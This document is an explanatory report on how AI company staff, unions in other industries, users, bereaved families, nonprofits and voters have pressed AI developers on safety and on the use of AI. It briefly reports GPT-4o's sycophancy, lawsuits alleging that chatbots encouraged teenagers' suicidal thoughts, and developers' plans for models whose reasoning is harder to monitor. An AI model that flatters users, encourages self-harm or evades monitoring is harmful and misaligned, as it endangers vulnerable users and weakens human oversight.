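Job candidates may be able to influence companies without organising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and claims that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

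This mechanism avoids Olson's free-rider problem, because each candidate gets the job they wanted and only has to explain the choice. It also makes a threat to leave more believable, since a researcher unhappy about testing has somewhere better to go. Suppose a practice costs a developer $50 million a year, and its absence drives away three candidates who are each worth $20 million a year. The developer would gain a net $10 million a year by adopting the practice.

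By the same arithmetic, the developer will save more with a $5 million imitation if that satisfies the candidates. They often cannot tell it from the real thing until they arrive. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, then made narrower agreements. This fits the pattern, although the public alarm that week could also explain the promise.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates' statements may give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits, because people who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it is proud of. He objects more fundamentally to the strategy behind it, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so getting rivals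 to copy them would not justify the faster race. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei was describing his own company's success and did not say which practices had spread in this way. Companies' internal recruiting records would be better evidence, especially if they showed a rival changing a policy soon after losing candidates over it.

### What US law lets employees do together

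The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that AI researchers should organise, and that they can do so without a formal union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. A company cannot legally dismiss them for joining a group, planning demands together or striking over those conditions. But it can hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards. The act also excludes supervisors, which may leave out some senior researchers.

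Alexander thinks many safety demands could count as demands about working conditions. Whistleblower protection and the size of a safety team are obvious examples. He thinks recursive self-improvement also qualifies because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. A general fear that AI will kill everyone probably does not qualify, because the legal test would be whether the danger was worse for employees than for other people.

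Employees can still strike over matters outside their working conditions, but the law then doesn't protect them from being fired. Alexander thinks this matters little for top researchers, because a company could not easily replace dozens of them and would face a public scandal if it tried. If he is right, their power comes mainly from being hard to replace and very little from the law. Legal protection would matter most to colleagues with more common skills, who would take a much greater risk by joining the same strike.

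Alexander also suggests that staff could make agreements across companies. Competition (antitrust) law limits deals between rivals, and The Irish Times reports that AI companies feared legal trouble if they agreed to slow down together. Alexander says that agreements between groups of workers attract less scrutiny. For example, OpenAI's managers might want a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor and argue that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's staff could refuse to work on it and ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if their company tried to build one. Neither company would then have to fear that the other would get ahead.

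Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of legality, particularly if executives had quietly arranged it. He is willing to accept the legal risk because he expects a court case to be slow and the penalties weak, but employees with less money might not share his confidence. A formally recognised union would have more protection from antitrust law and could require a company to bargain, but it would have to keep more strictly to workplace matters.

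Organised employees could also make a company's promises more believable. Alexander suggests that employees set a deadline for the company to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and make trouble if the company misses it. This would address the problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where a promise made under pressure loses its value when the pressure ends. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. But none of the 2026 protests at AI companies described here involved a strike, so nobody knows how many researchers would join one.

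### Should worried employees stay or leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which called on safety-minded staff to resign. A researcher who leaves stops helping to build more capable models and can speak more freely. Coxon's resignation received far more attention than most of the petitions.

The organisers of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff want employees who stay to use their leverage, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged them to ask how. People inside a company can refuse work, report violations and talk to evaluators. If the most worried employees resign one at a time, the company can replace them as they go, and those who remain will find it harder to organise. A group could instead threaten to leave together unless the company met a specific demand, which is the same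 kind of threat that brought Altman back.

Employees are probably least effective when they leave quietly or stay quietly. Alexander recommends that anyone thinking of quitting or reporting wrongdoing first consult Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to technology workers. He warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. They may also suspect whoever complained about the same problem internally.

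AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which makes both quitting and striking less attractive. Employees usually earn these shares over several years and may lose them if they leave early. In the worked example based on Nash, staff who could cost the developer 40 by walking out, at a cost of 10 to themselves, won 15 in safety spending. If they also owned 10% of the company, they would bear a tenth of its losses from a walkout and a tenth of its spending on safety, and they would win only about 12. With 30% they would win about 4, and with 37.5% they would win nothing.

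The 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI did not test whether employees would press a demand against their own financial interests, because the demand to reinstate Sam Altman served those interests. Employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. If they demanded on principle that a valuable model be delayed, they would be putting their own money at risk.

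Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public, although OpenAI has said it will not do so in 2026. Employees may be especially reluctant to cause trouble just before a listing. Once they can sell their shares, the money could serve as a strike fund, making it easier to refuse work or resign. Alexander urges employees to act soon anyway, because he expects AI to start replacing researchers.

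### Rivals whose staff do not organise

Even if employees at OpenAI and Anthropic united, they could not bind other developers. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model that employees at both companies had refused to build. The more capable these rivals are, the more a one-sided safety rule would disadvantage the companies that accepted it, and the harder their managers would resist. Employees can therefore expect to win precautions that put their employer at little disadvantage more easily than a long delay. Alexander hopes that an agreement between the two groups of employees would at least give governments a starting point.

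Governments have been reluctant to slow AI down. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, six technology executives did sign the White House accord, agreeing to work with independent auditors. But the accord is voluntary, so a company whose managers lose interest could ignore it unless its staff, customers or the government gave them a reason not to.

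## What have workers in other industries won over the use of AI?

Screenwriters, actors and cleaners have won contracts that limit how their employers use AI, and an employer that breaks one can face arbitration. Most of the terms protect jobs, pay and credit. They bind organizations that deploy AI, such as film studios and hospitals, but place almost no obligations on the companies that build the models.

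### The Hollywood writers' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. It reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Writers could return to work on 27 September, 148 days after the strike began (DLA Piper, 2023).

The Guild made three demands about AI, which the law firm McGuireWoods lists. AI could not write or rewrite scripts, studios could not treat its output as source material, and nobody could use writers' work to train it. The writers won most of what they wanted on the first two. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, sets out the terms:

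- AI does not count as a writer, and its output does not count as a writer's work.
- If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script to revise, it must treat that person as the first writer, not as someone rewriting another author's script.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer when it hands over AI-generated material.

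Under these terms, a studio can still generate a script with AI, but it cannot pay a human a reduced fee to fix it.

The contract did not settle the third demand, over training AI on writers' work. The studios did not agree to stop the practice, but the Guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or other laws already prohibit it. A promise from the studios would have had limited effect, because AI developers were not part of the negotiations. The Guild says those developers have already trained models on its members' scripts without consent.

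The next contract took only weeks to negotiate, Fortune (2026) reports, and members ratified it in April 2026 with 90% in favour (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 terms until May 2030 and adds one about training. If a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, including pay for writers, "if any". In the contract text (WGA, 2026), this covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for public-facing systems, so a studio that trained its own private model on the scripts would not have to tell the Guild under this clause.

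The quick settlement fits Nash's theory, since the 2023 strike had made the threat of another one believable. But although that strike was partly over AI, the writers' main concern in 2026 was their health fund, and they used most of their leverage on it. WGA (2026) projects that the contract will bring the fund at least $321 million in extra money.

### From breach to arbitration

Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI, gives it to a writer without disclosing this and pays only a rewrite fee. It has broken the disclosure rule and the rule about first writers. The dispute would then typically go through these steps:

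1. The writer reports the studio to the Guild.
2. The Guild files a grievance, a formal complaint that the studio has broken the contract, and the two sides try to settle it.
3. If they fail, an arbitrator hears the evidence and makes a decision. An arbitrator works like a private judge, and the Guild and the studios agree in advance on a list of people who can do the job.
4. If the studio ignores the decision, the Guild can ask a court to enforce it.

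A studio that dislikes the disclosure rule in the writers' contract has to follow it until the contract expires, and then has to persuade the writers to give it up. Google's staff could not hold the company to its pledge on weapons and surveillance when it dropped the pledge in 2025, because Google had made the pledge on its own and could withdraw it without their agreement.

Some contract promises are no easier to enforce than a voluntary pledge. The 2026 agreement requires studios to tell producers that only certain people can request a rewrite, but a studio that fails to do so can't be taken to grievance or arbitration.

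Arbitration also deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the studio underpaid the writer by $50,000 and the arbitrator orders it to pay only that amount. If the writer had a 50% chance of discovering the AI's role, cheating still saved the studio $25,000 on average. Repayment alone cannot deter a company that cares only about money unless it is certain to be caught. The rule therefore also depends on studios wanting good relations with writers or fearing the next strike.

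### Actors and journalists

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the resulting film and television agreement. A studio needs an actor's informed consent to create or use a digital replica of them, and generally has to pay the actor for it. It cannot use replicas just to avoid hiring background actors. Later agreements extended similar protections to animation, sound recordings and video games.

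The agreement is weaker on synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that do not copy a particular actor. A studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but needs no individual's consent. The difference makes sense in terms of bargaining power, because a studio that wants a famous actor's face has to get it from that actor but can create a synthetic performer without any particular person's cooperation.

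Journalists have also won contract terms on AI. By May 2025, more than three dozen American newsroom contracts mentioned AI, and some of the stronger ones required journalists to oversee AI-assisted work. This protects jobs and also protects readers from errors. Such agreements still cover only a minority of workers. Marciniak cites a European survey in which 20% of service-sector unions reported having a collective agreement on AI.

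### Patient safety at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit health system with 12.9 million members, has been in a long dispute with its mental health staff in Northern California. About 2,400 of them held a one-day strike on 18 March 2026, joined by more than 23,000 nurses, according to the Associated Press's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026). Kaiser did not use AI for therapy, but the mental health workers' union feared that it would once the technology was good enough.

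Kaiser workers want the company to promise that AI will only assist them and never replace them. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* reports that Kaiser has offered to bargain if new AI changes their working conditions. An arbitrator could find that Kaiser had broken the union's version of the agreement if it replaced a therapist with AI, whereas Kaiser's version would require the company to negotiate without promising any particular result.

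The two sides also disagree about what Kaiser's software already does. In July, therapists told a hearing in San Francisco that technology, rather than licensed professionals, was deciding whether patients needed treatment. One said the technology produced a treatment plan in under two seconds after a series of questions. Kaiser replied that its online screening tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that patients can phone a person at any point, according to CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI to San Francisco*. The dispute was unresolved at the time.

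*Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) links dangerous delays and missed diagnoses to a decline in triage staff and the growing use of AI-powered systems. If both changes happened at once, it is hard to tell how much of the harm the software caused. A contract that restricted AI would not help patients who were waiting because Kaiser had too few people to assess them.

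A ban on replacing therapists would also protect jobs whether or not it protected patients. If a future system could safely treat people who now wait months for an appointment, the ban might harm them. Requiring a clinician to check each recommendation addresses safety more directly.

Kaiser did reach an agreement on AI in 2025 with a different group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) that a joint subgroup spent more than 150 hours on the subject. The agreement commits Kaiser to seek workers' input at every stage, to use AI to complement clinical judgement, and to tell staff about new monitoring technology. A task force of five union and five management representatives will share information, discuss concerns and make recommendations.

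The hardest question was how early to involve workers. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers defined a problem that AI might solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and about coordinating decisions across a large organisation. The parties left it to the task force to work out a process for early involvement.

Kochan and colleagues credit a cooperative style of bargaining for the agreement but add that workers also need leverage, because it makes managers more open to compromise. Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so he was not a detached observer. The terms may matter as much as the bargaining style. A task force that makes recommendations commits an employer to far less than a promise never to replace anyone, which could help explain why the Alliance had an agreement while the therapists were still bargaining.

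Elsewhere at Kaiser, more than 4,000 pharmacy, laboratory and other workers won a contract with AI safeguards in 2026 after a three-day strike, MyNewsLA reports.

### A Danish company that answers for its algorithms

Hilfr is a Danish platform through which households hire cleaners. Hilfr and 3F's *Collective Agreement* (2024), signed by the company and a large Danish union, lets cleaners challenge an algorithm's decision as if a human had made it. Deleting a cleaner's profile counts as dismissal, and Hilfr must give written notice and explain which facts it relied on and how it weighed them. An algorithmic decision that significantly affects a worker is invalid without such an explanation.

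Ilsøe and Bjerre point out in *Collective bargaining on Danish cleaning platforms* that this approach focuses on the employer's responsibility for decisions rather than on technical descriptions of the algorithm. A cleaner can challenge a dismissal without understanding the software, because Hilfr has to justify its decision. The rule also affects which software Hilfr can sensibly use, because decisions may not stand if the system cannot supply reasons for them.

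The cleaners' bargaining power explains little of this agreement. Hilfr started the original negotiations in 2018, hoping that better working conditions would distinguish it from competitors, and the union was hesitant at first. The agreement is therefore a better example of a firm wanting rules. But collective agreements cover about 84% of Danish workers, so a Danish company may have more reason to seek one than a company in a country with weak unions.

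Hilfr has only about 40 employees, few of them union members, and Ilsøe and Bjerre think it is too early to judge the agreement's effects. But two rights from the 2018 version, including notice before the platform deletes a profile, helped inspire parts of the EU's Platform Work Directive. The directive requires human oversight and review of significant automated decisions, and EU countries had until December 2026 to write it into national law. As with the black lung strike, legislation can extend protections to many more people than the workers who first won them, although no strike was needed in this case.

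### Are these safety standards?

The writers' rule about rewrite fees makes AI-generated scripts less profitable, but it isn't a safety standard because it doesn't make anyone safer. The actors' consent rule does protect people from the misuse of their faces and voices, without requiring any test of the technology.

The newsroom rules on human oversight and the therapists' demands about clinical decisions come closer to safety standards, because they put a person between the system and the public. Hilfr's duty to explain its decisions is a kind of monitoring, though it mainly benefits its workers.

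None of these contracts requires a developer to test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. A film studio could not accept such a duty on OpenAI's behalf. It could buy only models that had passed certain tests, but the terms described here do not require that either.

### When rules for deployers backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives the mathematics behind the earlier warning about weak rules that bind only deployers. In its model, a developer first raises a product's safety to a level x. A deployer then adapts the product and can raise its safety further, to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is y. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

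If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: y/2 − x²

deployer: y/2 − (y − x)².

With no rule, each company does best by adding 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a rule requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the deployer will make up the difference. The deployer still earns a tiny profit, so it complies rather than leave the market. It has no reason to go beyond 0.49, so the product ends up less safe than without the rule.

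| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the last row, both companies earn more and the product is twice as safe. An informal promise would not achieve this, because the deployer would profit from doing less once the developer had done its part. A rule that binds both prevents this, which gives companies a reason to want regulation.

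Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the deployer will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A rule cannot backfire in this way if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Customers pay for safety. They may not if the people at risk are outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack.
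- The deployer can add whatever safety the developer leaves out. A hospital can check a treatment plan, but it probably can't remove a model's ability to write malicious code.
- Penalties are strict enough that everyone obeys.
- The developer knows about the rule and adjusts to it. A contract at one hospital is unlikely to change the behaviour of a developer with thousands of customers.

Most union contracts do not fit the model well, because they do not set a minimum level of safety. The closest case would be a widespread requirement for clinicians to check an AI system's recommendations. The model shows that a supplier could then spend less on accuracy because it expected staff to catch the mistakes, but this is not evidence that any supplier has done so.

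### Do workers and safety campaigners want the same rules?

In late 2022 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI should be wary of allying with workers who feared losing their income to it. Digital artists had just held a mass protest against AI-generated images, and some wanted to lobby for stricter copyright law. Barnett thought the rules such workers wanted would reduce catastrophic risk only by coincidence.

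Barnett gave copyright as an example. A strict law might restrict developers to very old or freely licensed material. Researchers could then lose access to data that would help them make AI safer, while developers could still build more capable models with more computing power and better algorithms. Bad rules might also be hard to replace. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, because there might then be no time to wait for better rules. He expected to have more time than that, but progress since then has made his exception more relevant.

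The writers' campaign partly supports his objection. Their demand to keep scripts out of training data is the kind of rule he had in mind, and the Guild is still pursuing it. In October 2026 the Guild backed The New York Times in the newspaper's copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A victory might get writers paid, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

Other demands serve both workers and people concerned with safety. Workers want to know when software has made a decision about them and to have a person review it. Safety advocates want the same transparency and human review because these help to expose a system's mistakes. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that AI safety and the protection of workers belong together. They blame competition between developers for insecure jobs as well as for rushed releases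 with too little testing, and warn that replacing human workers could weaken people's control over society. However, they also want developers to pay royalties for training data, so their programme includes some of what Barnett opposed.

Unions and safety campaigners can use the same language for different aims. A therapist who reviews an AI system's treatment plan may protect a patient, but will learn nothing about whether the underlying model could attack a power grid. Unions' support for rules aimed at catastrophic risks is better evidence against Barnett. SAG-AFTRA's president signed the letter in favour of SB 1047, and California's main union federation backed SB 53, though neither bill was mainly about protecting their members' jobs. Safety campaigners can therefore propose well-designed rules and ask unions to support them, without endorsing every rule that unions want.

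### Proposals for stronger bargaining rights

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* on 30 November 2026 in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The paper argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protection. It cites limits on surveillance and protections against job losses that unions have already secured, and urges policymakers to pass bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

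The PRO Act, which has not become law, would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. It would also provide for mediation and then arbitration when a new union and an employer cannot agree on a first contract. Both changes would strengthen unions, but workers might still choose to bargain for pay or health insurance rather than over AI.

Another provision of the PRO Act could matter more for AI developers. American law generally prevents unions from picketing or boycotting one company to put pressure on another, and the act would lift many of those restrictions. Hospital staff could then target the developer that supplies their employer's software as well as the hospital itself. To hurt a large developer, though, they would probably need help from workers at many of its other customers.

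## What leverage do users, voters and local residents have over AI developers?

Users can cancel subscriptions, families can sue, voters can replace legislators, and residents can block the data centres that developers need. People have used all four tactics against AI companies since 2024. Most of their gains concern harms they could see themselves, such as a chatbot's conversations with a teenager or a data centre's use of local water. They have won very little on whether developers test their models for catastrophic dangers.

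### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal

Many Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones after OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market research company Sensor Tower. On 28 February people uninstalled the app almost four times as often as on the day before. Claude, made by Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's demands, rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

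The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13% on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, when fewer people are at work. By Sunday the total was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. Sensor Tower's estimates end on 3 March, so they do not show how many people stayed away.

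OpenAI would lose $24 million a year in revenue for every 100,000 subscribers who cancelled a $20-a-month plan. It would lose less if free users left, because answering their questions uses expensive computing power. The organised part of the boycott looked small at first. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers after the news, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

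Altman soon conceded that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI kept the contract. Its employees were also objecting that week, so the amendment can't be credited to the departing users alone.

This boycott had two advantages that a boycott over safety testing would lack. The dispute was front-page news, and users could switch to a company that had publicly taken the other side. Few users know which dangerous abilities a developer tests for or could tell whether a rival tests more carefully.

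### The protest that brought back GPT-4o

Users had forced a clearer reversal six months earlier, in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). However, many people considered GPT-4o less safe.

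That spring OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o and restored an earlier version because the update was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Sycophancy can be dangerous if a model agrees with a user's delusions or encourages a harmful plan. GPT-4o kept its reputation for trying to please even after the update was withdrawn.

Many of the protesters were emotionally attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that about 27% of 1,482 social media posts from the protest expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that happened with GPT-4o, OpenAI's design choices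 helped create the pressure that made the model hard to retire.

Some protesters wanted general rules as well as their old model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts and found arguments about how much notice companies should give before retiring a model, and about users' rights to choose one. Such rules could protect consumers, but they would also slow the withdrawal of a model that turned out to be harmful.

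When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o after all, users protested again but failed to stop it. OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among paying customers, because free users could not choose it, but OpenAI probably still had much less revenue to lose than in August. A simpler explanation is that subscribers had had enough time to switch. OpenAI (2026) says it had brought the model back because some of them needed more time to do so, and by February they had had six months.

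### How dependent users protect a company

Politicians may also hesitate to regulate a service that people depend on. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue that governments defer to companies such as Google and Amazon partly because of lobbying and threats to invest elsewhere, but also because politicians fear angering the many people who use these services every day.

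Culpepper and Thelen call this advantage "platform power", which they think a company has only if people both depend on its service and like it. People also depend on their electricity supplier, but few are fond of it, so they want the state to keep its prices down. By contrast, a 2018 survey found that 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while only 39% wanted the government to do so.

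Users can stop protecting a company when a dispute sets their interests directly against the company's, or when an event makes them think as citizens rather than as customers. For example, in 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that American and British agencies were collecting data from large technology companies. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law that few people had noticed, and the outrage helped strengthen it. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that there have been too few such cases to test their theory systematically.

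Their argument predates ChatGPT, but the GPT-4o protest fits it. It suggests that users will resist a rule that takes away a model they already rely on, much as drivers resisted the seat belt interlock. They have less reason to resist a rule that requires testing a model before release, because they are not yet attached to it. A government that wants to avoid a fight with users should therefore regulate early.

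### Families who sued over chatbots

Lawsuits by bereaved parents have changed chatbots more than any boycott. In the best-known cases, changes followed within about a year:

- In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship.
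- In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility.
- In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents limit how their children use ChatGPT and can alert them to signs of acute distress.
- In October 2025 California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

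The Raines sued over GPT-4o about two weeks after OpenAI had restored the model at other users' request. The company therefore faced opposing pressure from customers and a bereaved family.

OpenAI announced its parental controls within a week of the Raines' lawsuit, long before any court could have ordered it to pay damages. At that stage, the publicity probably mattered more than the expected cost of losing. Garcia and Matthew Raine also testified before a Senate committee, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. Their legal claims gave them leverage, but they were also acting as policy entrepreneurs, seeking protections for other people's children.

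SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, gives only whistleblowers a right to sue. The difference makes some sense, because a grieving parent can identify the product and the company. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, victims might never learn which model was involved, and the developer could not pay for all the damage.

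State governments have cited harm to individual users in lawsuits that seek wider limits on AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had offered children guidance on self-harm. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October over similar harms, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They want the court to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

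If a judge granted either request, lawsuits that began with a chatbot's effects on teenagers would restrain frontier development. But a judge may well prefer a remedy that matches the injury, such as better protection for suicidal users, because a ban on self-improving models does not follow naturally from evidence that a chatbot encouraged suicide.

### Suing before a catastrophe

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

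The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, as does the state's own case against OpenAI. It argues, roughly, that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models but keep building stronger ones, and so endanger the public. It cites as evidence cyberattacks by AI agents and the chief executives' own warnings about the end of civilisation. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the suit also points to recursive self-improvement, because the risk could grow as companies hand more of their research to AI.

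The nonprofits are asking for more than any other affected group described here. A court order would cost the companies far more than a boycott or a damages award, and it would apply to five competitors at once, so none could gain by holding out. But it would be hard to persuade a judge to grant one, because courts generally want plaintiffs to show that the defendant has already hurt them. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, which is a small injury compared with halting an industry.

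A judge may also think that the decision belongs to elected politicians. OpenAI made that argument in 2025 when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show it was safe. The plaintiff writes in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. He had gone to court only after he failed to get a state law passed.

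### Bargaining over data

AI developers need text, images and other data, and the people who produce this data could in theory demand safety conditions in return. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over the use of their data. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, and limits on what the company may build with it.

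Information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to worsen this old economic problem, because it can extract the value of a work without reproducing the parts that copyright protects. Individual producers would then earn little, and most of the value would go to the few companies large enough to collect and process everything. But an organisation that controlled access to many people's work could charge for that access.

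Such an organisation would face a severe collective action problem. Suppose a million writers supply equal shares of a collection of text that is worth $1 billion a year to a developer. One writer who refuses access costs the developer at most $1,000 a year, and probably much less, because other people have written similar things. If all million refuse together, the developer loses the full $1 billion. But as more writers join the boycott, the developer will pay more to a writer who breaks it.

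Withholding data is also a weaker threat than withholding labour. An employer cannot use work that a striker has not done, but a developer may already have copied a writer's earlier work and trained on it, so the writer can withhold only new work. Writers who set terms together could also be breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such bargaining is legal.

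Class actions partly solve the organising problem, because one lawsuit can cover thousands of people who take no action themselves. In a case over Anthropic's use of pirated books, authors expected about $3,000 for each work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers thought this far too low, since the law allows up to $150,000, and sued Anthropic and five other companies separately. People with strong claims have a reason to leave the group, and the group loses bargaining power when they do.

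The judge in the Anthropic case ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use and that storing pirated copies was not. If other courts agree, a developer could buy one copy of each book and train on it without anyone's permission, and authors would have little to withhold. The authors' lawsuits have also been about money. A data coalition could bargain for safety tests, but its members might prefer to be paid, like the staff in the earlier example based on Nash.

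### What voters think of AI

Americans support AI regulation by large margins. In September 2025, a Gallup poll found that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

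It is less clear how many people vote on the issue. In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both could be true, since people may call an issue important when asked about it alone and still put the cost of living first. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

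Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that every demographic group in a 2025 survey ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance all ranked fairly high. Legislators who follow these priorities would have a stronger electoral reason to regulate hacking by AI than to prevent a loss of human control, though the same tests could help with both.

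### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Two groups with money from the AI industry spent heavily on opposite sides of the regulation debate in 2026. Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, wanted light federal rules, while Public First wanted stricter ones. The table gives the totals reported by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
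| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate does not show that it had more influence. In the most direct contest, a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

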